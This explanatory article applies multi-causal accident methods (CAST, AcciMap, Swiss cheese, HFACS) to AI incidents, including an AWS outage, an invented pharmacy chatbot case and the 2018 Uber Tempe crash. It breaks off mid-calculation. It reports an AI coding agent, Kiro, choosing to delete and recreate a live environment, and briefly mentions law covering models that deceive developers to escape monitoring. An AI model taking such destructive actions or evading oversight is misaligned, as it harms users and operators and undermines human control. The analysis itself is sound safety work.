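# Multi-causal accident analysis applied to AI incidents

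## Why one cause is rarely the whole explanation

Multi-causal accident analysis explains an accident by the combination of conditions, decisions and events that produced it, instead of by one decisive fault. Safety engineers and psychologists developed its main methods in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing. Researchers have recently begun to apply them to failures involving artificial intelligence (AI), which are often publicly attributed to a single cause, such as a distracted operator, a bad label or a faulty update.

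A small outage at Amazon has been explained both by an AI agent's action and by the permissions on an engineer's account. In mid-December 2025, a customer-facing system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, went down for 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises a Financial Times report of February 2026, engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding agent that can act on a user's behalf, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the outage was the result of "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the engineer's role, the set of permissions attached to the account, had been misconfigured, and that the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs in one of 39 regions. Amazon added that the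 same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand.

Amazon and the Financial Times's sources agree on most of the events but disagree about which of them to call the cause. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, though it calls this a coincidence. The Financial Times's sources also talk about permissions. They say AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer, with the engineer's access, and did not require the second approval that such changes normally need.

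The public AI Incident Database defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system had an alleged part in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that near harm covers behaviour that would have hurt someone under slightly different circumstances, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, reserves "incident" for actual harm and classes near misses as "AI hazards", although it counts an organisation's financial losses as harm to property. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar split in legislation. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" requires realised harm, while California's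 SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The wider definition is more useful for studying causes, because a near miss can expose the same weaknesses as a disaster with far less harm.

A postmortem is an organisation's written account of a failure. In a single-cause postmortem, the writers name one decisive cause and base the remedy on it. They often call it the root cause, meaning that the rest followed from it and that removing it should prevent a repeat. "Contributing factor" is a more modest term for any condition, decision or omission that helped make the harm possible or worse.

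### The but-for test

*Actual Causation*, a chapter in a casebook on injury law, sums up 95% of the law on what counts as a cause in one rule: a breach of duty caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred but for the breach. More generally, any factor is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it.

The Amazon outage had several necessary causes. The service would have stayed up if Kiro had not deleted the environment, and the deletion would have failed if the engineer's role had carried narrower permissions. The outage also depended on the engineer's decision to let the agent proceed and on AWS's practice of giving agents whatever access their operators have. The missing second approval was probably necessary too, though this is less certain because a tired reviewer can approve a bad change.

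If the outage needed four of these factors together, removing any one of them would have prevented it. Each factor was necessary and none was sufficient alone, so the test cannot identify one of them as the root cause. Sidney Dekker takes this view of accidents in general in *The Field Guide* (2017), a handbook on investigating human error, and concludes that there is no such thing as a root or primary cause.

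The test has well-known defects. It counts too many things as causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation* gives the example of an assassinated president, who would not have died if his grandmother had never given birth to his mother, though nobody would call that birth a cause of his death. The test can also miss real causes. Suppose two automated jobs had each been about to delete the same environment. Then E = A ∨ B (∨ means "or"), and removing either job would not prevent the outage, so neither passes the test, even though together they plainly caused it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law* says such problems have led many theorists to conclude that there is no purely empirical concept of causation.

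The test is still good enough to assess Amazon's defence. An AI agent made the error in December, even though a person could have made the same one, as Gizmodo acknowledges in *Amazon reportedly pins the blame for AI caused outage on humans*. Amazon's claim that the same issue could arise with any tool is about other possible outages. It is useful for prevention, since a narrower role stops errors by both people and AI agents, but it does not show that AI played no causal part in December. The AI Incident Database's editors have met the reverse problem with reports of facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, which *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes. The database requires that an incident would not have occurred without an AI system, but the harms that the human guards impose might remain if the cameras were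 removed.

When many factors qualify as causes, people choose which one to call "the" cause according to their purpose. Someone looking for a person to blame will name the engineer. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed that the "root cause" regularly turns out to be a human error by whoever was closest to the events, such as a pilot, a process operator or a train driver. Someone who has to restore the service will point to the misconfigured role, because they can change it tonight. Liability is a separate matter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains, causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility, and people often answer for harm that others caused. For prevention, the most interesting factor is the one most likely to recur elsewhere, perhaps the practice of lending agents their operators' permissions. An investigator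 can always go further back, to whoever approved that practice and the pressures they were under. Rasmussen therefore argued in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that finding causes after the event depends on a pragmatic stop-rule. Investigators tend to stop when they reach something familiar that they know how to fix.

Not everyone accepts that the choice of cause depends so heavily on purpose. *Causation Outside the Law* examines the position of the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who held that the line between causes and "mere conditions" is often a matter of fact, which people draw in ordinary life before any court gets involved. We blame a fire on the dropped match, because dropping it was unusual, and treat the oxygen as background. This distinction rules out conditions such as Amazon's servers having electricity, but it leaves more than one candidate,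 since excessive permissions and a missing approval were both departures from AWS's normal practice. Amazon had also introduced Kiro only that July, so there was little evidence of what an agent normally does with such access.

### From falling dominoes to control

Accident researchers have spent about ninety years moving away from single-cause explanations. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), the American safety writer Herbert William Heinrich attributed 88 percent of accidents to "unsafe acts of persons". The figure remained in use for a long time, although one safety consultant told Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that it is questionable to describe Heinrich's work as research. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, date Heinrich's domino model to the same year. The model describes an accident as a row of falling dominoes, and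 the safety officer's job is to remove one.

Bell Laboratories then developed fault trees in 1962. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and works down, through "and" and "or" branches, to the failures that could produce it. The two formulas for the Amazon outage are small fault trees, so this method could already represent several causes at once. Its weakness is what analysts put at the bottom of the tree, usually broken parts and human slips, each with a probability. Say a plant has four protections, each of which fails once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, all four fail together once in 100 million demands. But a single decision to cut maintenance can disable all four, and then the chance of disaster is roughly the chance of that decision. Something similar happened at the pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed thousands in 1984. Poor maintenance,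 flawed design and economic pressure undermined many separate defences there, as the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson recalls in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*.

Later models include those shared, distant causes. The psychologist James Reason pictured defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident passing through when the holes line up. Some of the holes are latent conditions, which are weaknesses present long before anyone notices them. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) extended the analysis to managers, regulators and governments, and led to the AcciMap diagram. In 2004 Leveson published STAMP, a model in which accidents come from inadequate control over a system's behaviour, whether or not any part of it breaks.

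An accident can happen even when no part is broken. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, during a restart after maintenance. Operators were warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed since then and nobody had repeated them. The ethylbenzene did react, and gas built up. An automatic system shut a line to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed, and this trapped the gas. Leveson points out that no physical control failed until the reactor burst. An investigator looking for a faulty component would have found none, and would probably have blamed the operators, who had turned up the heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly.

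Software makes such cases common. It does not wear out, and Leveson traces most software-related losses to faulty requirements. With faulty requirements, the program does what its developers intended, but that behavior is unsafe where people use it. The older tools are still used. Of the eight methods Stanton and colleagues compared, fault trees were by far the most cited and tied with AcciMap for the top rating for methodological soundness.

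### Components and systems

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI developers have yet to learn what older industries learned from their disasters. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on carmakers who blamed crashes on drivers; AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases into the right classes. They object that developers keep repairing the model by raising benchmark scores, training it towards better answers, adding filters, and paying people to attack it before release. Each of these improves a component, but harm comes from the whole deployed system, which also includes data pipelines, user interfaces, reviewers, deadlines and how managers earn bonuses.

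Kroll and colleagues base their argument on safety being an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how a system's parts interact. Every part can meet its specification while the combination does damage, so testing each part separately cannot establish that the whole system is safe. Improving a part can even increase the harm. For example, a more accurate image classifier makes fewer mistakes, but in a surveillance system it also makes the surveillance more complete. Focusing on the model also shifts blame. When a medical chatbot recommends a drug that the patient must not take, they expect the blame to fall on the nurse whose job it had become to catch the mistake.

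The Kiro outage is a fairly good example of an accident that no single cause explains. The permission system enforced the role's permissions, and the agent made a change that those permissions allowed. Amazon says Kiro also asks for authorisation by default. The trouble came from letting a fast-acting agent use permissions that AWS had granted to a person.

Still, the two halves of the argument do not have equal support. One good counterexample, such as Moerdijk, is enough to show that safe components do not guarantee a safe system. It is much harder to establish that organisational remedies would make AI safer. Kroll and colleagues draw their lessons from catastrophes such as Challenger and Chernobyl, and after a catastrophe one can nearly always find a rushed schedule and an ignored warning. Their sample leaves out firms that had the same habits but no disaster. They acknowledge part of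 this problem, noting that little research has examined whether documentation practices improve safety and listing the usefulness of STAMP for AI among the open questions. They also do not dismiss technical work, since they call checking components a "necessary but insufficient precondition" for assessing a system.

### What single-cause accounts get right

The best argument for stopping at one cause also follows from the formula for the outage. If an accident needed A, B, C and D together, removing any one of them prevents it from happening again. An engineer can quickly narrow a role's permissions, then test the repair by attempting the same deletion and confirming that it fails, but nobody can run a comparable test on "a culture of haste".

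Cost also matters, because there are too many failures to investigate each one in depth. About 1,700 people die on British roads each year, and Stanton and colleagues, who favour deep investigation, accept that a national investigation branch could not analyse every fatal crash. They propose that it investigate major collisions and recurring types. AI incidents are also too numerous for a months-long inquiry into each. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that sifts about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and keeps around ten as incidents or hazards.

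Sometimes one cause does explain most of an incident. Kroll and colleagues mention Intel's FDIV bug, an error in how a processor divided numbers, which complete testing would have revealed. One may ask why the tests were incomplete, but a customer with a faulty chip needed one that divided correctly. Leveson also grants that many losses still result from component failures.

The weakness of fixing only one cause shows in the next accident, which will usually be different. Leveson sorts causes into three levels. The events that directly produce a loss are mostly unique to it. The conditions behind those events, such as a badly designed valve or an operator who missed a signal, recur in a limited range of settings. Systemic factors, such as production pressure, complacency and poor feedback, recur across whole organisations and industries. A single-cause remedy usually removes something from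 the first two levels and leaves the other causes in place, where they can contribute to a different accident.

Many software engineers would find this familiar from site reliability engineering, a discipline that large online services rely on. Kroll and colleagues cite it as proof that technology companies can manage whole systems when they want to. Its practitioners write "blameless" postmortems, which aim to improve the system and avoid making individual blame the main remedy. They also agree with management in advance on an error budget, a tolerable amount of downtime. Once a team has used it up, new launches can be postponed, and an executive who overrides the rule must produce a postmortem.

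Amazon has a process called Correction of Error, which it says it has used for more than two decades. Its response to the Kiro outage went well beyond the cause it named in public. Besides dealing with access controls, it introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. Peer review addresses the missing second approval, which the phrase "user error" leaves out. "Single-cause" therefore describes the press statement, not how the engineers think. Their methods still have a limit that matters for AI, because site reliability engineers protect uptime, which the company wants anyway, and accept a planned amount of failure. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues argue, the commitment has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

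## How each method is carried out

The methods are easiest to learn on a single small accident, such as this invented one. A pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about its own-brand medicines. In March the chain replaces its children's fever syrup with a version twice as strong. In April a father asks the chatbot how much to give his daughter. The chatbot answers 10 millilitres, which was the right dose of the old syrup but is twice the right dose of the new one. The girl falls ill and spends a night in hospital. The company announces that its dosing table was out of date, corrects the entry and considers the matter closed.

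Four safeguards were meant to keep the error from reaching the child. The chatbot took doses only from the table, so it could not make one up. An automatic filter compared the dose in every draft reply with the table. A duty pharmacist then approved or blocked the draft on a screen that showed the table entry next to it. Finally, each reply included a reminder to check the label on the bottle. The label was correct, but the father had bought the syrup many times before and did not look.

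### CAST

CAST is the procedure for analysing an accident with Leveson's STAMP model. Her textbook *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) lists nine steps, and analysts can start one before finishing the previous one. Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, group the same work under five headings, which are easier to follow.

The analyst first identifies the loss, the hazard, the safety constraints and the events. In this case, the loss is a child harmed by medicine. A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss, here "customers receive dosing advice that is unsafe for the product on sale". Writing "the chatbot gives a wrong dose" would be a mistake, because it singles out one component before the analysis has started. A student assignment from MIT OpenCourseWare warns against this mistake and tells students to describe the state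 of the whole system.

The safety constraint restates the hazard as a requirement that the service must not give advice that is unsafe for the product on sale. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson also writes constraints for when prevention fails. For the pharmacy, one might be that the company must discover unsafe advice and warn the customers who received it. This goes further than the company's announced correction to the table, which protects future customers but not parents who got the same reply in March and still have it on their phones.

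A system that contains AI can have the same hazards as one that doesn't. For example, an out-of-date paper leaflet could also have produced the pharmacy's hazard. Walsh and Schulker reviewed 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that 7 kinds of loss and 14 hazards covered them. They concluded that neither the losses nor the hazards were specific to AI, although the unsafe actions leading to them may be.

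The analyst finishes this step by listing the events in plain words, without judging them. In this case, the new syrup goes on sale, and the table keeps the old dose. Two customers complain that the chatbot's dose differs from the one on the bottle. The father asks his question, the pharmacist approves the reply, and the father gives the dose. Leveson considers such a chain superficial but necessary, because each event gives the analyst a question to ask, such as why nobody acted on the complaints. Her teaching example, a toxic gas release at a fictional chemical plant, has 26 events, from rain getting into a tank to medical teams arriving by air.

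Next the analyst draws the control structure, which is made up of loops. In each loop, a controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The controller has a picture of the process's state, which Leveson calls a process model. If feedback is wrong, late or missing, this model becomes inaccurate, and an action that seems sensible to the controller can be dangerous. Analysts usually draw the structure as boxes and arrows, but a table can hold the same information.

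| Controller | What it controls, and how | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Sets budgets and staffing | Number of questions answered each month |
| Product team | Decides when a medicine goes on sale and informs the shops | Sales figures, reports from shops |
| Chatbot team | Maintains the software and the table | Error logs, customer ratings |
| Duty pharmacist | Approves or blocks replies | Draft reply, table entry |
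| Chatbot and filter | Produce and check the dose in the reply | Customer's question, table entry |

Two connections are missing. The product team tells the shops about a new medicine but doesn't tell the chatbot team. Complaints go to customer service, which has no channel to anyone listed in the table.

An action by any of these controllers can be unsafe in four ways, which Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, lists as follows, with examples here from the pharmacy:

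- Nobody takes the action. The chain does not suspend dose replies when the new syrup goes on sale.
- Somebody takes the action and thereby creates the hazard. The pharmacist approves the 10-millilitre reply.
- The action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order. The chatbot team corrects the table weeks after the new bottles have reached the shops. (Correcting it too early would also be unsafe, since customers with old bottles would then give half a dose.)
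- The action goes on for too long or stops too soon. The chain does suspend dose replies, but resumes them while both strengths are still on the shelves.

Everything on this list except the suspension that ended too soon happened in the invented accident.

The third step takes most of the time. For each controller, the analyst writes down its safety responsibility, its role in the loss, and why it acted as it did. The pharmacist was responsible for stopping unsafe replies and contributed to the loss by approving one. The screen showed 10 millilitres as the correct dose, the filter had already passed the draft, and sixty more drafts were due that hour. A bulletin in February had mentioned the new strength, but nothing on the screen reminded the pharmacist of it.

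Leveson tells analysts to start from the assumption that people meant well and that their behaviour made sense to them at the time. This helps analysts find causes beyond the individual. If they record that the pharmacist compared the draft with a wrong reference, rather than that the pharmacist should have noticed, they can go on to examine the reference instead of stopping at a reprimand. Even when someone proves to have been incompetent, Leveson wants to know why the organisation hired them for the job and kept them in it. Analysts do not have to excuse everybody, however. In her chemical plant example, the analysis plainly records that corporate managers ignored a plant manager's warning that higher production would cut into safety margins.

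*Engineering a Safer World* shows how much difference the rule makes with a real accident, in which a chemical tank overflowed and injured several workers. The official report concluded that the control room operator should have known from the available evidence that the tank was filling. Leveson reviewed the evidence as it stood before the overflow, and most of what the operator could see indicated that the tank was not filling. The control panel showed the valve as closed because it displayed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The flow meter showed no flow. An alarm that should have sounded at 7.5 feet was out of order, which the operator did not know. A higher alarm did sound, but it gave a false warning about once a month and had never before signaled a serious problem.

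The investigators pointed out that the operator could have called up trend data and seen the flow. Leveson answers with Dekker's distinction between data that are available somewhere and data that a busy person can observe. The pharmacy's February bulletin was available but not observable on the approval screen.

Answers to the "why" question also tell the analyst whom to examine next. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* examines Comair flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The runway was too short, and nothing on the aircraft had failed. The pilots believed they were on the longer runway and that their airport chart was accurate, but construction had changed the taxi route. The analyst therefore turns to the airline, which had received a fax about the changes and did not pass it to the crew, and to the publisher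 of the chart, whose staff relied on software to alert them to new airport data. The airport and the aviation regulator come next. The analyst adds a controller only when the actions of someone lower down cannot be understood without it, which keeps the diagram from growing without limit.

For a program, the analyst answers "why did it make sense?" by examining its inputs and design. The chatbot's only information about strength came from the table, as its developers intended. Moving up from the chatbot, the analyst finds that the chatbot team expected the product team to report any change of dose, while the product team thought the table updated itself from the product database. Nobody at the pharmacy was responsible for keeping the table current, which is one of the two ways Leveson says a constraint can break down. The other is that those responsible for enforcing it do not exercise enough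 control.

The fourth step is to look for flaws that don't show up in any single controller's entry. Walsh and Schulker examine the overall design, missing feedback, and communication and coordination. The pharmacy has problems in all three areas. Its three internal checks depend on one table, complaints never reach anyone who could act on them, and two teams each rely on the other. Leveson adds change over time, or drift. Perhaps the chain sold thirty medicines when the chatbot launched, and one pharmacist kept the table by hand. Five years later it sells four hundred, that pharmacist has left, and the updates have stopped without anyone deciding to stop them.

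The analyst ends with recommendations. For the pharmacy, the main one would be that no medicine goes on sale in a new strength until a named pharmacist has signed off its table entry. Another would be to send complaints about doses to the duty pharmacist the same day. Leveson also favours warning signs based on the assumptions behind a design. At the Moerdijk plant, a routine check for changes in the catalyst would have provided one. The pharmacy could count the medicines whose label is newer than their table entry, and treat any number above zero as a danger even if nobody has been hurt.

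STPA uses the same kind of control structure as CAST, but it is done before any accident. The analyst defines losses and hazards, draws the control structure, and then considers all four ways each control action could be unsafe and what could cause each one. Here the analyst would have listed both the suspension that ended too soon and the late correction of the table, at a time when fixing the procedure would have taken an afternoon.

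The size of STPA's advantage over older methods is less certain than its inventors have sometimes suggested. Leveson and Thomas (2018) say in their handbook that in every evaluation, STPA found all the causal scenarios that traditional methods did, and many more. Leveson (2026) is more careful. She says that there are very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, the review method common in the chemical industry, and that published ones often involve simple systems and inexperienced STPA teams. The comparison she rates highest concerned a fertiliser plant, where an expert HAZOP team proposed 436 actions but missed a requirement for cutting off a valve, an omission that later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

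### AcciMap

An AcciMap is a one-page diagram of the whole accident, with the events at the bottom and society at the top. *The AcciMap approach*, a guide from the oil and gas industry group HPOG, gives a template with six rows. The analyst fills in the lowest rows first, then looks at higher levels for what contributed to each immediate cause. An AcciMap for the pharmacy might look like this, with a remedy added at each level.

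| Level | Decision, condition or event | Remedy, and who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Society and market | Rival chains advertise instant answers | Hard for any one body to change |
| Government and regulators | The regulator approves the new label but has no rule about doses published elsewhere | Regulator: require a list of every place where the company publishes the dose |
| Company policy and budget | Management cuts the duty pharmacists from two to one | Management: restore the second post |
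| Organisation | No procedure connects a new strength to the dosing table | Head of products: block sale until the entry is correct |
| People | The pharmacist approves the reply; the father relies on habit | Chatbot team: show the current label on the approval screen |
| Equipment and events | Chatbot, filter and screen all use the old entry | Chatbot team: give the filter a separate source |

The analyst uses the rows only for sorting and does the analysis by drawing lines between them, from causes down to effects. HPOG applies the but-for test to every line. Each effect must also follow from its cause with no step missing.

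This check can remove factors as well as add them. Cutting the second pharmacist looks like a typical organisational cause, but it fails the check because the second pharmacist would have seen the same wrong entry on the same screen and would probably have approved the reply too. Analysts therefore take the staffing cut off the map and drop its remedy. In a CAST analysis the cut could stay, because the workload helps to explain why the pharmacist relied on the screen. Analysts using the two methods on the same facts may therefore give management different lists of causes and remedies.

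The test is harder to apply near the top of the map. An analyst can say with some confidence that a block on sales would have stopped the accident, but can do little more than guess whether the chain would have run its chatbot differently without competition. Two careful analysts might guess differently.

HPOG also requires every causal chain to reach at least the organisational level, which counteracts the habit of stopping at the operator. Analysts need some rule for how far to go because, as the guide notes, they could in theory trace any chain back indefinitely. But an analyst who must always continue to the organisation will always find an organisational cause, so the presence of one on an AcciMap is weak evidence that it mattered. It is better to judge this by whether the line below it passes the but-for test.

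HPOG and Leveson give conflicting advice on wording. HPOG advises that each box show how things might have gone differently, so it prefers "inadequate training" to "training" and accepts "operator failed to monitor temperature". Leveson says phrases such as "could have" and "should have" are almost always a sign of hindsight bias. "Pharmacist failed to notice the wrong dose" follows HPOG's advice but would mislead a reader about what the pharmacist could see. At the organisational level and above, however, HPOG keeps individuals out of the wording, and its recommendations have to name the party responsible for each change.

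### Swiss cheese and HFACS

In a Swiss cheese analysis, the analyst lists the defences in the order in which the danger reaches them, then identifies where the hole in each one was and how long it had been there. Reason distinguished active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are errors and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, and they take effect immediately. The pharmacist's approval was one, and the father's failure to read the label was perhaps another. Latent conditions exist before the accident begins. Here, all three internal checks had depended on one table since the chatbot launched, but this dependence did no harm until a medicine changed strength.

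HFACS turns this picture into a checklist. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us about accident* (2019) traces it to work by Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann in 2001, and counts it among the four systems methods in wide use since the turn of the century. Shappell and Wiegmann developed it for aviation. An analyst sorts each finding into one of four categories:

- Unsafe acts are errors and violations by the people closest to the accident, such as approving the reply.
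- Preconditions for unsafe acts include fatigue, workload, poor communication and badly designed equipment. The misleading screen belongs here.
- Unsafe supervision covers poor oversight and planning, or a known problem that a supervisor leaves alone. If the pharmacists' supervisor had seen the complaints and done nothing, that would count.
- Organisational influences are resources, climate and procedures set higher up, such as the missing procedure for updating the table.

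Fixed categories let a safety officer with two hundred coded accidents count how often supervision was a factor, which is difficult with two hundred different control diagrams. But the categories also restrict what the analyst can record. The original four cover only the organisation, so they have no place for the regulator. The chatbot also fits poorly. It produced the dangerous reply, but the unsafe acts category covers only human acts, so the closest match is the technological environment, under preconditions. An analyst who follows the categories will tend to put the pharmacist at the centre of the accident, even though software produced both the error and the two assurances that it was correct.

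### The arithmetic of layers

The usual case for several layers of defence is a multiplication. Imagine 10,000 questions that would each lead to a dangerous reply if the pharmacy had no safeguards, and let each of the four safeguards miss 10% of the dangers that reach it. If they miss independently of one another, the share that gets through is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or 1 question in 10,000.

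Now let the table entry be out of date for 1% of the questions. In those cases the chatbot, the filter and the pharmacist all fail together, and only the label is left. The share becomes

(0.01 × 0.1) + (0.99 × 0.0001) = 0.001099,

or about 11 in 10,000. Of the 100 questions with an outdated entry, 10 get past the label. The other 9,900 questions contribute about one more. So a condition that is absent 99% of the time raises the risk elevenfold and accounts for ten of the eleven failures.

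Testing each safeguard separately would hardly show this. Across all questions, the filter now misses 10.9% instead of 10%, a difference most testers would attribute to chance. The same goes for the chatbot's lookup and the pharmacist. Multiplying these measured rates gives about 1.3 in 10,000, roughly an eighth of the true figure.

The sum can also help decide where to spend money. A filter that missed only 1%, a tenth of the current rate, would lower the total from 11 to about 10, because it would still read the same table. Halving the number of outdated entries would lower it to 6. The company's remedy, correcting the syrup's entry, removes one outdated entry but does not change how often new ones appear.

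Leveson and Thomas recount a similar case on aircraft in 2013. The manufacturer of a lithium-ion battery had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had valves to direct smoke away from the cabin, but the malfunction that produced the smoke also shut down the unit that powered the system operating those valves.

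Kroll and colleagues place the Swiss cheese model among older ideas that safety science has outgrown, because in it "failure is assumed to be random". The familiar drawing of the model gives that impression, since its holes seem to lie anywhere and an accident seems to happen when they line up by chance. Kroll and colleagues also warn against multiplying small failure probabilities, because doing so gives organisations a false sense of control.

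Reason introduced latent conditions because holes are often not random. Decisions by designers and managers create them, and one decision can open holes in several slices. On this account, the outdated table is an ordinary latent condition, and the second formula is as much a Swiss cheese calculation as the first. Multiplying the miss rates assumes that the misses are independent, but the model does not require anyone to multiply them.

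The drawing is still a poor guide because it shows four slices and four holes, with nothing to mark that three of the holes have the same cause. An analyst who already suspects a shared cause can add it, but a control diagram would show three arrows from the same table, which would be hard to overlook. The slices also can't show a defence that does damage, like the automatic system at Moerdijk that protected the flare from liquid but trapped the gas. Slides published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, treat cheese slices and dominoes as different names for one chain-of-events model. The slides leave open whether that model is right and focus on whether it gives the most useful explanation for preventing accidents. The cheese model is useful enough for a quick check of whether defences share a weakness, provided that someone checks every pair of slices.

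### A yardstick for comparing lessons

A fair comparison starts from a real document that gives the single-cause account, preferably the best one available, such as an investigator's finding or the company's technical postmortem. A press statement is too weak a baseline because any of these methods will produce more causes, and a longer list may contain nothing that anyone can use. The analyst then notes which factors each method adds and at what level they lie, from the equipment up to government. Somebody identifiable must be able to act on each added factor, so "improve the safety culture" doesn't qualify until the analyst specifies who would do what. The added remedy must also be one that could have prevented this loss, or at least a similar one.

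*The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) analyses one Google Maps incident twice, and shows why the single-cause analysis used for comparison has to be a good one. Google had imported a US Census dataset that listed Indianapolis as "Indianapolis city (balance)", and names like this reached the public map. An ordinary root cause analysis found that the evaluation tool could not detect wrong city names and that the import policy did not specify which states to sample. It recommended automatic checks, a review of prominent cities and a team to examine important datasets.

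CAST added an explanation of the policy. Problems in earlier datasets had been spread evenly, so the import team believed its existing checks would catch them, and this was its first Census dataset with city information. CAST also added an explanation of the slow recovery. Engineers took a long time to withdraw the dataset because they did not know how large the problem was and because responsibility was split between them and the import team.

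In Barroso's example, root cause analysis identified an organisational factor, the missing sampling policy, and led to an organisational remedy, the proposed review team. It had therefore already found part of what CAST is supposed to contribute, although his summary table describes root cause analysis as "technical only" and as treating symptoms. CAST clearly added the finding that responsibility for withdrawing a dataset was divided between two teams. Their managers could have agreed in advance who was responsible. That would have shortened this incident without preventing it, and it would help with any bad dataset, including one whose city names are correct.

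The pharmacy's announcement names one cause, the outdated table, and one remedy, correcting the entry. CAST adds that no one was responsible for updating the table and that complaints did not reach anyone who could act on them. The AcciMap adds that the regulator's approval extends only as far as the label, though this connection is speculative. The Swiss cheese analysis adds that three checks relied on the same source, which CAST also found. Blocking sales until a pharmacist has signed the table entry would have prevented this accident and the same accident with any other medicine. The head of products could order this change but would not learn from the announcement that it was needed.

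## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90, was driving itself with an experimental system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to supervise the system and take over in an emergency, sat in the driver's seat.

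Few AI incidents have left such a detailed public record. Twenty months after the crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). By then a British team had analysed the crash with eight methods, so their results can be checked against the findings of investigators with full access.

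### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The table combines the software's log with the video of the operator, both as the NTSB reported them.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; label "vehicle", not in the car's path | Looking down |
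| 5.2 | Label "other", stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Label "vehicle", stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Label "vehicle", moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Label alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Label "bicycle", stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Label "bicycle", moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Label "other", stationary, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it | Looking down |
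| 1.2 | Label "bicycle", fully in the car's path; one-second delay begins | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; alert sounds, gentle slowdown planned | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Car at 39 mph | Steers left |

The software detected Herzberg in good time but never correctly predicted her path. It predicted an object's movement from its label and its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It then could not calculate a speed, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When the software labeled her a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough to build up a new history, it predicted that she would continue along the lane beside the car, as vehicles and bicycles normally do, although she was walking across it.

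Correctly labelling the victim as a pedestrian might not have been enough to prevent the crash. The software did not initially predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk, although it could infer that they were crossing after tracking them as pedestrians for long enough. Uber's operators were trained to handle jaywalkers and told investigators that they encountered them on the road. Uber therefore knew about this hazard and relied on the operator to deal with it.

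The braking rules also relied on the operator. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking (jerk) faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second in case the hazard was a false alarm or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If, after the delay, braking within those limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

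A rough calculation shows how these rules combined. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22.5 metres from Herzberg. If a car starts at speed v₀ and brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d, its final speed v follows from

v² = v₀² − 2ad.

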